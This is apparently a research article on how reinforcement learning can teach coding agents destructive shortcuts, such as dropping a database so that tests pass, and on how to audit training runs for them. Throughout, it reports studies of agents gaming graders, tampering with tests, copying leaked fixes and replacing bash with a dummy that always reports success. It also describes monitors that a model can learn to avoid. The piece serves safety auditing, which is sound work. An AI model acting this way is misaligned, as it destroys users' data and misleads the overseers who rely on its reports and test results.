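The agent could guard against data loss by exporting the database before dropping it, which might take two more steps. Under plain pass-or-fail scoring, the export doesn't change the reward, so training gives the agent no reason to start doing it or to keep doing it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the two steps lower the expected reward from about 0.86 to 0.84, so training teaches the agent to skip the export. Yet for an owner with L = 100, a good export is worth that reduction as soon as q exceeds about 0.02%.

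An agent scores even worse if it stops to tell the owner that the migration would require deleting orders, because it hasn't passed the tests and so gets 0. Golubev and colleagues recognise that a reward based only on success encourages their agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely, and say that agents in real use must learn when to abstain.

### When the tests reject honest work

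The 60% pass rate for repair assumed that the tests accept a correct repair, but often they don't. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 bug-repair tasks. The usual check on such tasks is that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that they accept every correct fix.

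The audit looked at individual assertions, the single checks inside a test:

1. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated every assertion in the tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. They could see the bug report, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often agents solved the task.
2. If either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, coding agents wrote a concrete alternative fix that followed the bug report but differed from the reference in the disputed detail.
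3. The agents ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected an alternative that its author model considered a reasonable reading of the report.
4. On 374 tasks, mostly those where the two models disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's fix and they debated. This cleared 171 of them.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the bug report didn't specify. In one task from the data library pandas, the report specifies a warning but not its wording, and the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original project. In another task, 30 of 40 training attempts did what the report specified and got no reward, while the only rewarded attempt went beyond it.

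Running a test proves that it rejects a particular patch, but a model mostly judges whether that patch is a fair reading of the report. Both models upheld 963 of the verdicts, or 48% of the tasks. Two of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the audit on 33 of 45 suspect assertions. The true share may therefore be somewhat below 55%, but it would still be very large. Repairing the tasks gave better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the bug report, the base model passed on average 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

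SWE-Gym's tests score a patch, so an agent can't pass them by dropping a database, and the audit didn't look for destruction. The audit is still relevant because it gives a figure for the pass rate of honest work, one of the two numbers in the comparison. A faulty test tilts the comparison towards destruction only if the destructive route avoids the fault.

In the web shop, suppose a hidden test checks that each order that had no customer number now belongs to a customer called "unknown", a name nobody gave the agent. A reasonable repair that sets those orders aside for review fails. After a rebuild there are no such orders, so the test has nothing to check and passes. If the test rejects a third of the repairs that would otherwise pass, the pass rate for repair falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the rate for rebuilding stays at 0.9, and the gap widens from 0.3 to 0.5. But if the test instead requires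 a column name the agent wasn't told, it may reject a third of the passes on both routes. Repair then falls to 0.4 and rebuilding to 0.6, which shrinks the gap to 0.2.

Tests also pass some patches that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that passed on the tasks they had kept, and found that at least 26% were wrong, mostly spread across tasks of every difficulty. They counted a patch as wrong only if a script exposed something it had broken. Tests this loose favor any approach that leaves damage behind, including rebuilding.

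Trainers commonly deal with bad tasks by dropping those that the model never solves, as Golubev and colleagues did in their second stage. But this filter keeps bad tasks that the model sometimes solves. In the audit's sample of the original tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, as did 20% of those solved sometimes. Dropping the never-solved tasks brought no clear improvement on new tasks, while training on audited tasks of matched difficulty improved results by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks.

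The filter may do more harm than good when a task rewards destructive shortcuts. A version of the migration task could have tests that reject every legitimate repair but accept a rebuild. If one attempt in four rebuilds the database, the pass rate is around 25%, so the task looks suitably hard and the filter keeps it. The model then learns only from successes that dropped the database. An auditor can't tell this task from a good one from pass rates alone, and has to look at what the passing attempts did.

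## What reinforcement learning does with the difference

In the web-shop task, rebuilding the database passes 90% of the time and repairing it passes 60%. Because of that gap, reinforcement learning makes the agent rebuild more often instead of repairing. The agent shifts faster or slower depending on how the trainer compares attempts, and it can't start to shift until it has tried rebuilding at least once.

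### From scores to updates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the agent's commands are samples from those probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine them. The usual method is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, write it as

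∇J(θ) = E[ Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) · Aₖ ]

Here J is the expected reward, θ stands for the model's parameters, and E is an average over attempts. π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the model takes action aₖ after everything it has seen so far, sₖ. ∇ log π gives the direction in which to shift the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage Aₖ scales the shift and reverses it when negative. An action's effect on the container matters only if it changes the advantage.

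Under GRPO, the advantage comes from comparing attempts at the same task. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, run eight rollouts per task and compute

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight rollouts of the migration, for example, two might rebuild the database and pass, while the other six repair it and only three of those pass. With five passes in eight, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

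| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 that rebuild and pass | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 that repair and pass | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 that repair and fail | 0 | −1.29 |

Rebuilding averages +0.77 and repair averages (3 × 0.77 − 3 × 1.29) / 6 = −0.26, so the update makes rebuilding more likely and repair, on balance, less likely. The update reinforces a successful repair exactly as much as a rebuild, but the penalties for failed repairs outweigh that reinforcement.

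Dividing by the standard deviation matters most on hard tasks. If seven repairs fail and a single rebuild passes, the mean is 0.125 and the rebuild's advantage is +2.65, more than three times as large as before. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but skips the division. The lone rebuild's advantage is then +0.875, still more than twice the +0.375 in the first group. A shortcut is therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks where honest work rarely passes, including tasks whose tests reject correct fixes.

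### How fast the habit could spread

A simple calculation illustrates how quickly an agent could shift to rebuilding. Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent rebuilds, and assume that each update raises the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.1 times the 0.3 gap in pass rates, or 0.03. Moving from a share of 10% to 90% raises the log-odds from −2.20 to +2.20, a difference of 4.39, which takes about 4.39 / 0.03 ≈ 146 updates. The share passes 33% after 50 updates and 69% after 100.

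The trainer's graphs would look healthy throughout, because the overall pass rate rises from 63% to 87% even as the share of attempts that pass by repairing the data falls from 54% to 6%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that expected reward depends on how many answers the grader accepts, regardless of how they split between correct answers and hacks, so the acceptance rate and the share of hacks can rise together.

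The 146 depends on several assumptions:

- The factor of 0.1 is arbitrary, and doubling it would halve the time.
- The agent has only two routes and already rebuilds in 10% of attempts.
- Both pass rates stay fixed.
- Sampling noise, other tasks and any penalty for drifting away from the starting model have no effect.
- The log-odds rise by the same amount however rare rebuilding is.

The assumption that pass rates stay fixed has some support. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical analysis that treats the model as choosing between reasoning patterns, makes the same assumption and reports that each pattern's success rate often stays stable during training. But a model can get better at repairing a database. If training raised repair's pass rate above 90%, the same arithmetic would favour repair.

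The last assumption is the most doubtful. Under a plain policy gradient with a single adjustable log-odds, the push is also proportional to p(1 − p), because a route the agent seldom takes contributes few samples. With the same factor of 0.1, going from 10% to 90% takes about 886 updates. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 3,160, compared with 80 under the constant-rate assumption, so a rare shortcut can stay rare for a long time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a related effect in a toy model, where training reinforces an action that is already likely instead of a better one that starts out rare. Rebuilding is the better action by the grader's standard, so this effect slows the shift from repair to rebuilding while rebuilding is rare, and it also slows any return to repair once rebuilding is common.

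Real training runs are even less predictable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems with exploitable loopholes. For each run, they recorded the onset, the first update at which at least half the rollouts hacked. A model that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach the onset sooner, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem, and also when the problems were ordered from easy to hard.

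Like the calculation above, their simulator tracks the shares of correct, hacking and other behaviour and shifts them on a log scale after each batch. However, the sizes of its shifts are fitted to real runs, and results on one problem can change behaviour on others. Its prediction of the median onset for held-out settings was off by 11.3%, while an estimate from five actual runs at those settings was off by 23.5%. The log-odds calculation is therefore a reasonable starting point, but an auditor would need to fit it to real runs before using a figure like 146 as a forecast.

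### Credit for every command

The trainer gives every command in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose one of the three successful repairs needlessly began with an `rm -rf` on a folder of customers' photos that no test reads. That command gets +0.77, the same as the edit that fixed the migration. Deciding which actions in an attempt deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and this trainer doesn't do it.

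Over many rollouts the error partly cancels. If the agent deletes the photos equally often in passing and failing attempts, the updates that make deletion more likely and those that make it less likely balance on average. In the group above, 5 × 0.77 ≈ 3 × 1.29. When a deletion doesn't affect the result, training therefore tends neither to teach the habit nor to remove it, apart from random drift. A length penalty weakly discourages it, because the command adds a step.

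The cancelling fails when the deletion occurs alongside an action that helps pass the tests. An agent that wipes the photo folder whenever it rebuilds the database will learn to do both together, although only the rebuild affects the tests.

A group in which all eight rollouts pass has no effect on the model, even if all eight dropped the database. An agent that always rebuilds produces such a group 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Li and colleagues filtered out overly simple tasks to reduce the number of such groups. This saves computing time but doesn't check the commands used in them.

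As one route takes over, fewer groups also contain both routes to compare. If the agent repairs in only 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups contain at least one repair. A trainer who later fixes the reward would have few examples of repair to reinforce.

### Quick attempts can count more often

The calculations so far count every attempt once. Many training systems are asynchronous, meaning that workers run attempts in parallel and the trainer updates the model as results come in. Yang and colleagues show how this can favour quick actions even when the score ignores time. If the agent chooses action x with probability π(x) and the action takes time Δtₓ, the number of samples the trainer collects in a period T is roughly

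nₓ ≈ π(x) · T / Δtₓ

Suppose a rebuild takes one minute, a repair takes five, and the agent rebuilds in 10% of attempts. Rebuilds and repairs then reach the trainer in the ratio 0.1 / 1 to 0.9 / 5, so rebuilds make up about 36% of the training data.

The proposed correction multiplies each update by the action's duration, which cancels the Δt terms, so rebuilds count for 10% again. Yang and colleagues prove that the corrected update points in the direction of the true policy gradient, provided samples arrive in inverse proportion to their duration. In practice, they divide each duration by the batch average to keep single updates from becoming too large.

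That proviso doesn't hold for every trainer. If each worker starts a new attempt as soon as it finishes the last one, and the trainer eventually uses every attempt, slow attempts arrive late but in their full proportion. The bias appears when the trainer updates on the first results and drops the rest, or when slow attempts time out. Weighting can't recover attempts that timed out. The training loop in Yang and colleagues' paper launches more attempts than it needs and updates once enough have finished, so an auditor should find out what happens to the late ones.

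Yang and colleagues tested the correction on 12 tasks from the data-science competition site Kaggle, using a small Qwen2.5 model that wrote machine-learning programs. On a task to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, training without the correction settled on a simple regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower program scored 0.65. With the correction, the agent found slower but better methods, and its best solutions improved by a modest 3.85% on average across the 12 tasks. Run times still fell as training went on, because high-scoring programs tended to be quick anyway.

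### The agent has to try the shortcut first

The growth calculation started with rebuilding at 10%. If the agent never rebuilds, no update can reinforce rebuilding, and several experiments suggest that agents often don't discover exploits.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type comes with a grader that has that weakness, and a secure grader shows whether a passing answer is genuine. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model could work out the exploit. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on these problems with reinforcement learning in many variations, including single attempts, retries with feedback, and different mixes of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the two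 graders' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and part of the gap came from honest attempts whose bugs the weaker tests missed.

The group then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack but differed in how readily they did so. Because they learned by imitating examples, these figures don't establish that GPT-OSS would discover the exploits by itself under reinforcement learning.

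Other evidence suggests it can. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 in a varied set of hackable coding environments. Nobody told the models that the hacks existed, and both found their first ones fairly easily, though their training curriculum encouraged exploration. One hack was destructive. In an environment with many tests that it couldn't overwrite, GPT-OSS replaced `bash`, the program that runs the container's commands, with a dummy that always reported success. Discovery varied by environment, and Kimi never found a hack in SWE-Fixer.

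Models that don't discover how to cheat during reinforcement learning can pick it up from earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the answer and one for the test, and let them edit both. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, and the filter had kept them because it checked only whether the test passed. When reinforcement learning followed this fine-tuning, most of the larger models learned to cheat within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in over 96% of evaluations, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

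A trainer who collects example attempts from coding agents and keeps those that pass may therefore keep some in which the agent dropped a database. In the puzzle, fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to affect training.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn the question of discovery into a number that a trainer can estimate in advance. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with a language model as the grader. Such graders wrongly accept some empty answers, including a lone "{". The exposure of each such pattern is the expected number of rewarded samples per update:

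exposure = rollouts per update × rate at which the model produces the pattern × rate at which the grader accepts it

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. The model produced the patterns far too rarely on its own to reach that level (19 of 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues had planted them through fine-tuning.

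The same calculation applies to the migration. If a trainer collects 256 rollouts of similar tasks per update, and the agent rebuilds in 1% of them and passes in 90% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 2.3. If it rebuilds in 0.1%, the exposure is 0.23. The threshold of 1.92 comes from one small model and one kind of task, and there is no reason to expect the same value for coding agents. Both rates are easy to measure before training by running the agent and counting how often it destroys something and how often it then passes.

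Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation only on problems the model rarely solved. On those problems, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy problems, which is consistent with the arithmetic for a rebuild that is the only attempt to pass.

The slow starts in these experiments offer little reassurance, because most of the exploits were odd things that a model would seldom do by accident. Dropping a development database and running the setup script is ordinary practice, and a model has probably been trained on many tutorials that recommend it. A model is therefore likely to start out doing this much more often than it outputs a lone "{", though these experiments didn't measure how often.

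### Settling on the first route that works

Exploration fails in the opposite way when the shortcut is also the obvious route. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned nine small grid puzzles from an older safety benchmark into text. The agent sees the grid and its available moves but not a description of the goal. In some puzzles, the reward used for training (the observed reward) differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the puzzles, using GRPO with groups of four.

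In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short path crosses a tile that takes points from the agent only when a supervisor is present. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it also earns reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled on stepping back and forth, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. The untrained models had scored near the minimum on both measures, so the gap between observed and hidden reward came from training.

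Island Navigation has no hidden reward, but it is the closest parallel to speed pressure. The agent loses a point for every step, and walking into the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water because failing quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal. The same can happen to a coding agent if the trainer penalizes failed attempts for their length, since a repair that fails after 30 steps then scores lower than one the agent abandons after five.

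Çağatan and Zhao tried to break the pattern with GiGPO, a method that compares individual actions taken from the same state. It made no difference because the models hardly ever sampled the safe route, so there was nothing to compare the exploit with. Prompting the model to explore only delayed the outcome. A small bonus for varied output did not change the outcome, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

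These results can be reconciled with EleutherAI's because the model tries a different route first in each experiment. In the grids, it starts with the exploit and never finds the alternative, while in EleutherAI's problems it starts with honest work and rarely finds the exploit. A coding agent facing a broken database could be in either position, depending on how readily it runs the setup script.

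The grids are very different from real software, and Çağatan and Zhao name coding agents as an important next step. Sokoban is the puzzle most similar to destructive action, because the agent can push a box and be unable to undo the move. They tested it only on four larger models, without further training, and the observed reward exceeded the hidden reward by 6 to 10 points.

### When a weak check does the ranking

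GRPO can only be as good as the grader's ranking. Li and colleagues studied this in C and C++ projects that fail to compile. A patch that doesn't compile is certainly wrong, but one that does may have just deleted the code that caused the error. The agents had no tests to run. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 1,110 compilation failures and evaluated it on 400 others.

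When every patch that compiled earned a reward of 1, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of genuine repairs stayed flat or fell. Suppose that in a group of eight patches, two repair the fault, three delete the offending code and three don't compile. All five that compile get the same +0.77, so training doesn't favour the repairs over the deletions.

Li and colleagues then split the reward. A patch received 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a second language model, Kimi K2.5, judged it equivalent to the developers' own repair. In the same illustrative group, the advantages become +1.44 for a repair, +0.16 for a deletion and −1.12 for a patch that doesn't compile. Repairs now rank above deletions, but training still slightly reinforces the deletion because its reward is above the group's average. Rewarding only genuine repairs would give them an advantage of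 +1.73 and everything else, including the deletions, −0.58.

In the experiment, the model trained with the strict reward repaired 47.5% of cases correctly, against 48.0% for the model trained from the same checkpoint with the split reward, a difference of two cases in 400. The strict-reward model also had a lower compile rate, and more of its attempts ended abnormally. Li and colleagues conclude that partial credit gives the model something to learn from while full repairs are still scarce, but the difference in correctness alone is thin evidence for that.

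Finer credit assignment helped more. The judge model also scored each step of the attempts that compiled, from 0 to 1, and the trainer used these scores to weight the update within a rollout without changing the rollout's advantage. Correct repairs rose from 48% to 53%, and the average attempt shortened from 23.5 steps to 17.0. Over all of training, the model went from 38.5% to 53.5%. Step-level credit had failed in the grids, where the models hardly ever took the good route, but here some rollouts already contained real repairs that the scores could identify. However, the scores depend on a fallible judge. In a human audit of 400 of its verdicts on whole patches, reviewers agreed with 360, and the judge's mistakes were more often accepting bad patches than rejecting good ones.

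Step weights of this kind can't go below zero, so in a successful attempt they can at most keep a needless destructive command, such as `rm -rf`, from becoming more likely. The command becomes less likely only through attempts that score below their group's average, so the deletion itself has to lower the score.

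## Looking for destructive shortcuts in training runs

An auditor can check from a run's records whether deletion raises an agent's score, lowers it or makes no difference. The records need to show how often the agent takes each destructive action, how often the attempts containing it pass, and how both rates change from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. The usual training graphs don't show these figures, and nobody can reconstruct them from the scores afterwards, so logging has to begin when the run does.

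### What to log

An agent can destroy files, uncommitted edits, database rows and tests, and no single record shows all of these losses.

| Record | What to keep | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Every command, with its directory, output and exit status | Deletions inside a script that the command starts |
| Files and repository | A list of files with checksums, plus uncommitted and shelved edits, at the start, before each destructive command and at the end | Changes inside a running database |
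| Database statements | Every statement that changes data or structure, plus row counts at the start and end | Someone deleting the database's files from outside |
| Final diff | The patch the agent submits | Anything Git doesn't track |

Suppose the agent in the web shop runs `make setup`, and the script behind that command drops the database. The command log contains only `make setup`, while the `DROP DATABASE` statement appears in the database server's statement log. If the agent instead stops the server and runs `rm -rf` on its data directory, the statement log won't record the deletion, but the command log will.

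The listing from just before a destructive command matters most, because it shows what the command could destroy. The harness passes every command to the container, so it can pause any command that matches a list of destructive ones, record the container's state, and then run the command. It should store these records outside the container, since an agent with root access could delete them if they were inside.

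The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* already records the command history, network accesses, Git operations, opened and edited files, and the final patch. To look for destructive shortcuts, an auditor would also have to record database statements and the state before each destructive command.

### Which commands to flag

Similar-looking Git commands can have opposite effects on unfinished work. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes two written definitions of discarding local changes, one by Anthropic's Opus model and one by OpenAI's GPT-6. They largely agree:

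- **Discards work:** `git reset --hard`, `git checkout` or `git restore` over modified files, a forced switch to another branch, `git clean -f`, and `git stash drop` or `git stash clear`, which delete edits the user had shelved.
- **Keeps work:** `git reset --soft`, `git restore --staged`, `git stash` itself, and `git clean -n`, which only lists what it would delete. An ordinary switch between branches also belongs here, because Git refuses to overwrite modified files.

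The GPT-6 version also excludes commands that merely appear in documentation. This matters for a text search because agents often print or write setup instructions.

An auditor needs similar lists for the other destructive acts. The database list would include `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and any `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause. The test list would include deleted test files, new skip markers and changes to the settings that select which tests run.

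### Separating harmless deletion from destruction

A flagged command is only a candidate. The auditor can sort the candidates in four steps:

1. Flag every rollout that contains a listed command or statement.
2. Compare the state before and after. Count the act as harmless if it removed nothing, or only things the agent had made itself or the project's build can recreate. Do the same if the task asked for the deletion.
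3. Count the remaining rollouts as having lost existing state, and note which act caused the loss and whether the rollout passed.
4. For each one that passed, put back what the agent removed, restart the software and rerun the tests. If they now fail, the agent passed by destroying something. If they still pass, the loss was needless.

In the web shop, restoring the old orders makes the update script fail again, so dropping the database was a destructive shortcut. If an agent had repaired the script and also deleted a folder of photos, restoring the photos would not make the script fail, so deleting them would not have been a shortcut. The fourth step is harder after a hard reset because the user's restored edits may conflict with the agent's. If they do, a person has to judge whether the reset was a shortcut.

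Suppose an auditor collects 400 rollouts from one checkpoint, eight for each of 50 tasks, and the search flags 150 of them.

| What the rollout did | Rollouts | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no listed command | 250 | 145 | 58% |
| Deleted harmlessly | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| Lost existing state | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| All | 400 | 250 | 62.5% |

Rollouts that lost existing state passed 85% of the time, compared with 59% (199 of 340) for all the others. If the auditor had relied on the command search alone, the pass rates would have been 70% for flagged rollouts and 58% for the rest. The gap would have been less than half as large because the flagged rollouts included harmless clean-ups.

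The auditor then takes the 51 passing rollouts in which the agent removed something, restores what was removed, and reruns the tests. In 42 of them the tests fail, so these are destructive shortcuts. In the other nine, the agent didn't need to remove anything to pass. The 42 make up 10.5% of all rollouts but 16.8% of the passes. The second figure is a better indicator of what the model is learning, because training reinforces passes. If the 42 counted as failures, the pass rate would be 52%.

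The auditor should repeat this count for each kind of act, since a grader may reward one and ignore another.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Pooling attempts from different tasks can make destruction appear to lower the pass rate when it raises it. Suppose an agent passes an easy task in 72 of 80 attempts and never destroys anything there. On a hard task, it passes 16 of the 40 attempts in which it destroys something and four of the 40 in which it doesn't, so destruction raises the pass rate from 10% to 40%. Over both tasks, however, attempts with destruction pass 40% of the time and attempts without it pass 63%.

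The auditor should compare the rewards of attempts with and without destructive shortcuts within each task that has both, then average the differences across tasks. GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, so training responds to this difference.

Pooling may also help explain why, in *The Verification Horizon*, rollouts that tampered with tests passed less often than average. The Qwen-Turbo model under review passed 59.99% of the time across all tasks, compared with 47.29% in rollouts that tampered with the tests and 41.47% in those that tampered with the grading scripts. Rollouts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time.

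A shortcut can also be common without improving results. *SWE-Master* normally blocks Git commands that could reveal the fix, and reports that the model's performance fell slightly in a test without the block. The paper suggests that the model was bad at this kind of cheating because it had never practised it, so its attempts succeeded less often than ordinary work.

### Following the count through training

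One checkpoint can't show whether training caused a habit, since the model may have started with it. The auditor needs to count destructive shortcuts on the same tasks, with the same settings, at several points in the run.

*LEGO-RL* shows how to track changes in agents' behavior with little effort. It applied a fixed set of rules to 420 transcripts from the start of a training run and 420 from the end. The share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the share in which it reproduced the failure before editing rose from 6.7% to 11.2%. The same kind of scan could count hard resets.

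A sample of 420 transcripts is too small to track rare acts reliably. If destruction rose from 1% to 3% of attempts, the auditor would expect about 4 cases at the start and 13 at the end, a difference of about two standard errors. Repeated attempts at the same task are usually alike, so the real uncertainty is larger. Trainers have far more data, though. *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 attempts for every training step. Trainers can search all of them for destructive commands, and need only a sample for the slower test of putting things back.

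A shortcut can spread during training while the pass rate stays high. *The Verification Horizon* compares training runs with and without its monitor. In the run without it, a growing share of the passing attempts relied on shortcuts that the monitor flags. The pass rate stayed high, but the share of all attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in the run.

Scores alone can make such a run look like a success. *EvoTrainer* (2026), which describes an automated training system, reports a model version with a validation score of 48.80. Automatic inspection of its behaviour found unusual Git commands and a late jump in response length. After the developers removed the leaked history, the score was 31.04. Selection by score alone would have promoted the leaking version as the best.

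A fall in transcript length might be a sign that the agent is learning to rebuild instead of repair, because rebuilding often takes fewer steps. It can also mean that the agent has become more efficient, so it is a reason to read transcripts rather than evidence of destruction.

### What developers have counted

Developers have published several counts of shortcuts, but the percentages refer to different things.

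| Source | Behaviour | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LEGO-RL* | Reading the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Not stated |
| *LEGO-RL* | Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% | Not stated |
| *LEGO-RL* | Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% | Not stated |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Tampering with tests | 3.69% | Rollouts |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Tampering with grading scripts | 8.25% | Rollouts |
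| *The Verification Horizon* | Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | Rollouts |
| *Maco-RL* | Copying existing code | 12.33% | All attempts at one type of task |
| *Maco-RL* | Copying existing code | 42.84% | Attempts that earned reward |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Confirmed reward hacking | Below 2% | Attempts in the final run |

The rates in LEGO-RL come from before the developers added their defences. The paper doesn't state whether they are shares of attempts or of tasks, or what the ranges span. An agent that edits a test file may also be adding a sensible new test. The figures therefore show that these behaviours were common enough to need defences, but an auditor can't use them as a baseline. One other figure in the same list has a stated denominator. In about 2.5% of the tasks the developers inspected, the grader itself applied the reference fix, so its verdict didn't depend on the agent's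 work.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor, built by the Qwen team, that searches each rollout for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original project's changes. Each entry gives the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. The trainer penalises rollouts that match a pattern. At intervals during training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of rollouts, mainly ones that triggered the monitor or passed, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

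The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. Averaged over the three, models trained without the monitor passed and triggered it in 28.57% of attempts, and passed without triggering it in 40.22%. For models trained with the monitor, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. The total pass rate was therefore about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it, so a trainer who looked only at total passes would have chosen the model that cheated more.

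However, the measurements come from the same monitor used in training. A model trained to avoid the monitor's listed patterns will trigger it less, and a shortcut missing from the list counts as clean. The reviewing agent reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The four measures are worth copying in an audit for destructive actions: all passes, all flagged attempts, flagged passes and clean passes.

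*Maco-RL* takes its figures from one early training run on CodeWorld tasks, in which agents write new features across several files. Agents found finished versions of the code in leftover build folders, software packages and caches, and copied them. They did this in about one attempt in eight, but in more than two-fifths of the attempts that earned reward. Based on these shares, an attempt that copied was about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as one that didn't. The tasks were hard, and in screening about 83% of the usable ones had no success in eight tries. This fits the earlier point that a shortcut helps most where honest work rarely passes, although the ratio pools all tasks.

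Before training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi's developers had a separate "hack agent" search the environments for exploits. They fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found nothing. During training, they audited transcripts offline, while a grading model confirmed exploits and set their reward to zero. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout, but that figure includes only what the grader could confirm, and the grader looked for reliance on leaked or outside answers. The environments may also have leaked more than the hack agent found. Gui cites a post by Vals AI, a company that tests models, titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer".

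Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* studied finished models, not a training run. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, in containers with no network access and no trace of the fix. Gui sorted the models' searches for the answer into three levels. The lowest was looking for later commits through normal Git commands, the next was reading Git's raw storage, and the highest was searching the rest of the disk.

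On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched, but the models differed widely. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 each had a match on only one of those ten. Both matches came from listing installed packages for a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that models learned to search from training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment observed only the resulting behaviour.

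### No published count of destruction

None of these audits reports how often agents wiped folders, reset repositories or dropped databases. *LEGO-RL* lists six ways its rewards went wrong, and none of them involves destroyed state. The Qwen team counted ways of finding answers and of fitting or altering the checks. *Maco-RL* describes copying. Gui's containers were read-only, so the agents couldn't have destroyed anything in them. The audits overlap with the four destructive acts only where agents edited tests, and the published figures don't separate deleting a test from changing one.

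Laboratories may have counted destructive shortcuts in training runs without publishing the results. *MiMo-V2.6* comes closest to reporting such a count. For office-style tasks, it describes checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases, but it gives no rates. It also reports that coding models trained without its grading model increasingly suppressed errors and relaxed validation to get tests to pass. Those changes hide faults instead of repairing them, but they don't delete data. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that out-of-scope actions that earned reward became more common during a training run, but such actions aren't necessarily destructive.

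An auditor therefore can't use the published rates to estimate how often training produces destructive shortcuts. The rates show that another shortcut, copying existing code, can appear in more than two-fifths of the attempts that earn reward. Whether dropping a database can become as common is an open question, but a trainer with the right logs could answer it for one environment with little work.

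### How an audit can miss destruction

**The trainer discards the container.** Under fresh replay, the trainer keeps only the patch for grading. If an agent emptied a data folder through a script, the last evidence may be deleted within seconds of scoring. Storing every container would be expensive, but the trainer can keep the changed files from all flagged attempts and from a random sample of the others. The sample also helps estimate how many destructive actions the command search misses.

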